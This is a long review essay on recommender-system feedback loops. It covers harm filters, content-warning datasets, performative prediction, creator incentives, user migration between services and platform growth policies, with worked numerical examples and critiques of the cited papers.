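The model assumes that the platform's filter is perfect, so it includes no direct harm. If one in twenty of the science fiction films that users clicked had slipped through the filter, this would add about 0.041 to the probability of harm, more than the 0.037 that the model counts. This kind of harm would also increase with clicks. Real platforms miss even content that users have reported. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and found that about 8 per cent of users who gave any negative feedback were later shown a video they had already reported.

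The gradient method also requires each user's preferences, the strength of the pull from each kind of item, and *c*. A platform could estimate some of these from clicks and rejections, but the harmful share would be harder to estimate if users find the harmful content on another site. The experiment requires no estimation, because the equations the method optimises also generate the users' behaviour.

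Chee and colleagues evaluate everything at the fixed point, so preferences have to settle. They give a mathematical condition under which this happens, and state that rescaling the vectors can always satisfy it. Multiplying the user's vector by ten and dividing every item's vector by ten leaves all the affinities, and therefore the scores, unchanged. But a consumed film now adds a vector a tenth as long to preferences that are ten times as long, so its relative effect is a hundred times smaller. Unless something else compensates, the rescaled model describes a much less impressionable user.

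Rescaling also leaves the product of the two lengths unchanged, and the condition limits that product too. For the experiment's 100 films and vectors of 12 entries, the product would have to be below about 0.0005. An affinity cannot exceed this product, so every initial score would be within about 0.05 per cent of 1, and the platform could barely distinguish between films by score. The bound in the proof also requires harmful items to pull at least as strongly as harmless ones, but the experiment assumes the reverse.

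The simulated users' preferences settled to within a tolerance of 0.001 whether or not the condition held, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary. This is decent evidence that the method can be used in these simulations, but the theorem doesn't explain why it works there. The theorem also doesn't show whether a real person's tastes, which respond to friends, news and age, ever come close to a fixed point.

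### Harm as a content warning

A single "Severe" rating treats a film as harmful to everyone or to no one. Dean's group has since worked on data that account for differences between people. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), Kovacs, Kazemian, Dean and Chee combine records of what people liked with content warnings written by the communities that use them. They argue that platforms should let users avoid sensitive content rather than ban it outright.

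The film dataset combines MovieLens ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where people vote on whether a film contains things that might upset them. It covers 32,604 films, 162,541 users, about 22.9 million ratings and 137 possible warnings. A film gets a warning if at least 75 per cent of the votes are "Yes", and counts as free of it if at least 75 per cent are "No". Otherwise, the film is classed as unclear for that warning. By this rule, 6,121 films contain blood or gore, and a dog dies in 1,298.

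The other dataset covers 306,111 works from Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, with about 1.3 million users and 45.9 million "kudos", the site's version of a like. Writers and readers tag works in their own words, and an earlier project had sorted the tags into 36 types of warning. Kovacs and colleagues added the public record of which users gave kudos to which works. The average work has 5,468 reads but only 150 kudos from identifiable users, so the data contain nothing about most readers, including any who were upset and left.

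Warnings cover both content that people tend to like and content they tend to dislike. Films with blood or gore have an average rating 0.15 stars lower than would be expected if the warning made no difference, while films with sad endings rate 0.05 higher. Pornographic fan fiction gets about 35 more kudos per work than expected, and works tagged for death get 40 fewer. Individuals also differ. In a sample of 1,000 MovieLens users, 57.3 per cent gave higher average ratings to films without gore, according to the paper's text, though a figure caption states the reverse.

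Kovacs and colleagues propose a measure called warning amplification to test whether recommenders push sensitive content. It divides the share of a user's top *k* recommendations with a given warning by the share of the user's history with that warning, then subtracts 1. If 10 per cent of the films in someone's history are gory and 5 per cent of the recommended ones are, amplification is −50 per cent. In a test with 100 recommendations for each of 1,000 users, personalized recommenders had the lowest amplification on both datasets, and it was generally negative. Recommending the highest-rated films produced the most amplification on MovieLens, while picking works at random produced the most on Archive of Our Own.

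This is mildly reassuring about standard algorithms, but the labels are too incomplete to support much confidence. About 79 per cent of the film and warning pairs have no votes, and the reported warning density of 3.49 per cent treats the warning as absent in those pairs. Among pairs with a clear verdict, 17 per cent carry the warning. People may vote mainly where they expect a problem, so the true figure could be anywhere between 3.49 and 17 per cent. Because missing votes count as no warning, a recommender that favours obscure films will look safer than it is. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the high amplification from top-rated films to a link between warnings and popularity, but their own tests find that seven of the ten most common film warnings are associated with lower ratings.

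The recommenders in the test were also weak. In a separate accuracy check on a tenth of the fan fiction, the personalized method, when making 100 recommendations, found users' held-out favourites at almost the same rate as random selection. A commercial system that predicts tastes well might produce quite different results for warnings. The test also takes each user's history as given, so it cannot detect the effect that concerns Dean most, which is that a recommender can gradually change the history against which amplification is measured.

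### Whose harm the data can measure

A warning records what a film contains, but whether the film harms someone depends on the viewer, and neither dataset records what each user wants to avoid. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap for conversational recommenders. They combine Does the Dog Die? with IMDb's severity ratings to score 24,408 films against 20 sensitivities. A specific warning overrides the general ratings, so a mild family film in which an animal dies gets the maximum risk score for a viewer sensitive to animal death. By this measure, 35 per cent of GPT-5.2's top-five recommendations violated the user's sensitivity, compared with 1.2 per cent for a small model trained on the same risk scores.

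A language model inferred the users' sensitivities from Reddit conversations; the users did not state them. Human checkers agreed with 93.3 per cent of the assignments in a sample of 50, but found that the films kept as correct answers respected the inferred sensitivity in only 74 per cent of cases.

Users' own reports avoid this guesswork, but they are rare. Even among the Kuaishou users who reported anything, 60 per cent reported fewer than one video in a thousand. De Toni and colleagues also found that people watched about the same proportion of a reported video as of any other, so watch time would not have revealed the problem. They knew of only one public dataset with explicit feedback from individual users.

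They use the reports to set a cut-off score that keeps the expected share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit, and replace the videos this removes with ones the user has already watched without complaint. Their guarantee assumes that what a user finds unwanted stays the same. Chee and colleagues drop that assumption. But to test their model on real people, someone would have to record which recommendations each person rejected, what they chose instead, and whether they were glad of that choice months later.

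## How populations of users, creators and competing services respond

The models described so far follow one user at a time. An algorithm can also change who comes to a platform, what creators make for it and which rival services people use instead. Performative prediction describes these effects only as changes in the data, and Dean's work on populations is motivated by this limitation.

### When a model changes its own data

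In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write *θ* for a deployed model and *D(θ)* for the data distribution that results from deploying it. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it induces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would induce.

A simplified version of their example shows the difference. A coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2*θ*, and the model predicts 0.5 + *θ*, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. Retraining moves *θ* from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and on towards the stable value of 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities of heads are both 0.75. The optimal *θ* is one third, which gives a prediction of 0.83 when the true probability is only 0.77. The higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which lowers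 the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. An optimal model can therefore have a lower expected error than a stable one, even though its probabilities are less accurate, because its predictions change the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too sharply to the model. They assume that the same model always induces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption and let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. In one of their examples, the data move a fixed fraction of the way towards *D(θ)* in each round. Dependence on past data can prevent retraining from converging. In another example, the old data and the new model both affect the next data with strength *ε*,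 and retraining converges only if *ε* is below one half, whereas the condition from the memoryless theory requires only that *ε* be below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the language of decision processes to describe performative prediction with memory, with the data distribution as the state. Dean's models instead specify who responds, what choices they have and how they make them. The two approaches overlap in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), which describes groups that grow or shrink according to how accurately a predictor serves them. It treats this as a special case of performative prediction with memory, in which the data are always a mixture of the same fixed groups. The extra structure makes it possible to work out which group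 leaves and where it goes.

### Creators who compete for exposure

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, a paper with Dean as senior author, model creators who choose what to make so that as many people as possible see it. Each creator picks an item vector of length 1. The recommender and the users stay fixed, and the probability that a user sees creator *i*'s item is:

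*p_i = exp(affinity_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(affinity_j / τ)*

The temperature *τ* sets how widely the platform spreads its recommendations. At zero, each user sees only the best match. A higher value can represent exploration, which means showing people less certain choices to learn about them. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no creator can gain exposure by changing their own item.

Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature *τ* is high enough, creators have almost nothing to gain by departing from content aimed at the average user. Exposure then rises almost in proportion to affinity, so one devoted fan is worth no more than two lukewarm users, and only the average affinity matters. At low temperatures, a creator gets no exposure from being a user's second choice, so it does better by being the favourite of a particular group.

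Suppose 60 users like only comedy, 40 like only horror, and two creators already make content for the average user. A new creator who copies them gets about 33 per cent of the exposure. By the formula above, a new creator who makes pure horror gets about 39 per cent at *τ* = 0.1. With more exploration, at *τ* = 1, pure horror gets only about 28 per cent, so the new creator gets more exposure by copying.

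The result depends on how the platform explores. If it instead shows a uniformly random item a fixed share of the time, every creator gets the same bonus whatever they make, so the bonus doesn't affect their choice between comedy and horror.

The paper proposes using such games to audit an algorithm before deployment. Platforms usually test changes on a random subset of users, but they cannot easily test how creators respond, because creators reach users both inside and outside the test group and take time to adapt. Hron and colleagues fitted recommenders to ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM, then simulated 10 or 100 creators who adjusted their items step by step. At *τ* = 1, the creators converged on similar content in both datasets. On MovieLens, where 71 per cent of the users are men, recommenders with 50 entries per vector gave creators more reason to target men than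 recommenders with three did.

The model assumes that creators can place a video's vector exactly where they want, but real creators can change a video without having that much control over its vector. An equilibrium may not exist, in which case creators could keep changing their content indefinitely. The audit is more useful for comparing the incentives under two designs than for forecasting what creators will upload.

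### Users who move between services

Users can also respond by leaving. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users who divide their time among several services. Each group shifts towards services where its risk, or average prediction error, is lower, and each service retrains to reduce the average risk across its current users.

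Both kinds of move reduce the same quantity, the total risk:

*total risk = Σ_i Σ_j β_i α_ij R_i(θ_j)*

Here *β_i* is the size of group *i*, *α_ij* is the share of its time spent on service *j*, and *R_i(θ_j)* is its risk there. The sum cannot rise when users move while the services stay fixed, or when services retrain while the users stay fixed. An isolated local minimum of the sum is therefore a stable equilibrium. A single group's risk can still rise along the way.

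Suppose one group is best served by a setting of 0 and another of the same size by a setting of 1, with risk equal to the squared distance between a service's setting and the group's best one. Two services, each with half of each group, both settle at 0.5. Nobody has a reason to move, but the equilibrium is unstable. If the first service gains a few extra users from the first group, retraining moves its setting slightly below 0.5, which attracts more of that group and drives away the second group. The services end up at 0 and 1, and the risk falls from 0.25 to zero for everyone.

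Dean and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If every group strictly prefers the one service it uses, the equilibrium is stable. A group can stay split only between services that are equally good for it and that it could not improve on, and a tiny change in the risks can upset that balance. Services therefore specialise without planning to.

This helps users on average, but specialisation can settle on a poor division of the market. Suppose two groups, each 45 per cent of the population, need settings of 0 and 1, and the remaining 10 per cent need a setting of 5. With two services, the lowest possible total risk is 0.225, reached when one is set to 0.5 for the large groups and the other to 5. But if one service starts with the first group and the other with the other two groups, they end up at 0 and about 1.73. No group wants to switch, yet the total risk is 1.31, nearly six times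 as high, and most of it falls on the small group. Finding the best division is a version of the k-means clustering problem, which is computationally hard in general, so there is no reason to expect short-sighted retraining to solve it.

According to the paper's analysis, if a service serves some of its users imperfectly and splits into two identical competitors, a small disturbance then moves the market to a state with lower total risk. In a simulation with 50 groups, repeated splits reduced total risk, but some groups were worse off after a new service appeared.

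Dean and colleagues ran a semi-synthetic experiment with 2018 census data from California. Three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, which ranged from 1.2 to 61 per cent of the population. Each group began almost evenly split among the services and ended up using only one. People do not choose between commute predictors, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test its assumptions about behaviour. They also note that segregation by race or culture may be harmful even where it improves predictions.

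### Platforms that grow or shrink

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, bring users and creators together and let both populations change in size. A policy sets *π_kl*, the probability that a user in group *k* sees content from creator group *l*. With *U_k* users and *C_l* creators in each group, the model first defines utility, satisfaction and exposure:

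*q_kl = b_kl + f_kl(C_l)*

*s_k = Σ_l π_kl q_kl*

*e_l = Σ_k π_kl U_k*

The utility *q* has a fixed part *b*, which measures how well the content suits the users, and a part *f* that grows with the number of creators, since a larger pool contains better work to choose from. Satisfaction *s* is what a user gets on average, and exposure *e* is the audience a creator group receives. The populations then respond:

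*U_k,next = (1 − η)U_k + η Ū_k(s_k)*

*C_l,next = (1 − η)C_l + η C̄_l(e_l)*

*Ū* and *C̄* are the populations that the current satisfaction and exposure can sustain. *η*, which may differ between groups, sets how quickly people join or leave. The platform's welfare is the sum, over all groups, of the number of users times their satisfaction.

In a simple example, a platform has a fixed population of 100 users and shows them all either creator group A or group B each round. Group A always gives each user a utility of 1. Group B gives 0.8 plus 0.01 per creator. It starts with 10 creators, and its size moves towards the number of users who see it, closing a fraction *η* of the gap each round. A myopic-greedy policy picks A because B's initial utility is only 0.9. Group B then has no audience and shrinks, so the policy keeps picking A. If the platform always picks B instead, with *η* = 0.1, B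 grows to 19 creators, then 27, then 34, and approaches 100. Utility per user starts at 0.9, passes 1 in the third round and approaches 1.8. After four rounds, total utility is 410, compared with 400 under the greedy policy.

A cautious trial, in which the platform sent only a tenth of its recommendations to B, would not reveal this. That exposure would sustain exactly 10 creators, so B would keep giving 0.9 however long the trial lasted.

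Kiyohara and colleagues split regret into two main parts to show how the greedy policy loses welfare. Policy regret is the welfare lost by not making the best immediate choice for the current population. Population regret is the welfare lost because the current population is worse than the one the best long-term policy would have built. The greedy policy has no policy regret, but its population regret in this example approaches 80 per round. Choosing B incurs policy regret of 10 in the first round, 1 in the second and none after that.

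Their look-ahead policy accounts for growth without simulating the whole future. For each candidate policy, it calculates the populations that the resulting satisfaction and exposure could sustain, then scores the candidate by the welfare greedy recommendations would produce with those populations. In the example, showing only A scores 1 per user and showing only B scores 1.8, so it picks B immediately. A platform can also mix the two policies, with weight *β* on look-ahead and 1 − *β* on greedy.

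### When the greedy policy is good enough

Greedy recommendation does well if quality rises linearly with the number of creators and at the same rate in every group. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and with one group of users, long-run welfare falls steadily as the platform mixes in more random recommendations. With several user groups, they prove only that an upper and a lower bound on welfare fall in this way.

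They describe greedy recommendation as optimal under these conditions, but the proof compares it only with random mixtures. Suppose two groups of 50 users prefer different groups of creators. Users get a fixed utility of 1 from their preferred group or 0.9 from the other, plus 0.01 for each creator in the group they are sent to. If creator numbers again match exposure, greedy recommendations lead to 50 creators in each group and a utility of 1.5 for every user. Sending all users to the same creator group would give one user group 2 and the other 1.9.

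According to the convergence theorem, the populations always have an equilibrium and reach one if they adjust slowly enough. But this also requires growth to level off, as it does in both of the paper's experiments. If the example with groups A and B could sustain 100 users per unit of satisfaction, an equilibrium under constant recommendation of B would require *U* = 100(0.8 + 0.01*U*) = 80 + *U*, which is impossible, and the platform would grow forever. Even when growth levels off, the outcome can depend on the starting point. In one of the paper's examples, the user and creator populations can settle at 0.97 and 0.94 or dwindle to 0.03 and 0.06.

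Kiyohara and colleagues use a further stability condition to argue that concentrated exposure permits equilibria with a few winners and many losers, while even exposure rules them out. This argument is weak because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an equilibrium that violates it may still be stable. By the same condition, a third equilibrium in the same example, with both populations at 0.5, is stable, yet populations that start at 0.51 move away from it. The support for spreading exposure therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

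### Two experiments and a disagreement about exploration

The synthetic experiment had 20 user groups and 20 creator groups and ran for 200 steps. The look-ahead policy, which knew the true dynamics, and uniformly random recommendations both produced more welfare than the greedy policy. Random recommendations kept the most creators, but the look-ahead policy produced more welfare than random recommendations did because it matched creators to users better.

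The second experiment used KuaiRec, a dataset from Kuaishou with 1,411 users and 3,326 videos. Kiyohara and colleagues sorted both into 20 groups and estimated utility from how much of each video people watched. As a creator group grew, more of its videos became available, and users got the best one. This time the look-ahead policy had to learn the dynamics from noisy simulated data. The greedy policy beat the random one, and the look-ahead policy was competitive with the greedy one. A mixture with *β* = 0.6 did best, though every mixture did quite well.

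The paper attributes the difference to how soon quality levels off. In the synthetic setting, a creator group's quality improved little beyond about 100 members, so further exposure did more good elsewhere. The KuaiRec result is less encouraging for the look-ahead policy because the greedy policy was already close to the best. That result is semi-synthetic, since the utilities come from real viewing but the arrivals and departures follow assumed curves.

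Kiyohara and colleagues favour spreading exposure among creators, whereas Hron and colleagues found that more exploration can discourage niche content. Kiyohara and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model holds fixed. In Hron and colleagues' exposure game, the number of creators and the total attention are fixed, so any attention one creator gains is lost by others, and more exploration reduces the reward for serving a niche. In Kiyohara and colleagues' model, exposure brings in more creators, better content and eventually more users. Creators in this model also cannot change their type of content, so niche creators may leave but cannot switch to the mainstream.

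However, growth alone does not justify spreading. In the example with groups A and B, an even split would leave B with 50 creators and give users an average of 1.15, well below 1.8. With only one kind of user, backing the group with the most potential is always at least as good as spreading in the long run. Spreading helps when users want different things and some creator groups have little to gain from a larger audience.

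### Admissions and peer review

Two papers from 2026 extend the group's work to institutions, though neither models a full feedback loop. In *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) point out that a school with limited places may reject an applicant it would have accepted in a different pool. They trained models on simulated admissions for real 2021 applicants to New York City high schools, then replaced some of those applicants with ones from 2022 while keeping the admission rules the same. Accuracy fell as the pool changed, even for the remaining 2021 applicants, and it fell further at schools that combine several rankings. A tool that tells students their chances could change the pool by altering where they apply, but the experiment doesn't model strategic behaviour.

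*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looks for favouritism between large language models (LLMs) in over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences. At one conference, ICLR, reviews written with LLM help seemed to give papers written with LLM help an extra 0.38 points. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the gap shrank to about 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. The original gap arose mainly because LLM-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers, which were more often LLM-assisted. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave almost every paper a score between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. Favouritism would have given authors a reason to use LLMs more. The study finds little sign of favouritism, but it does not track how authors respond to their scores.
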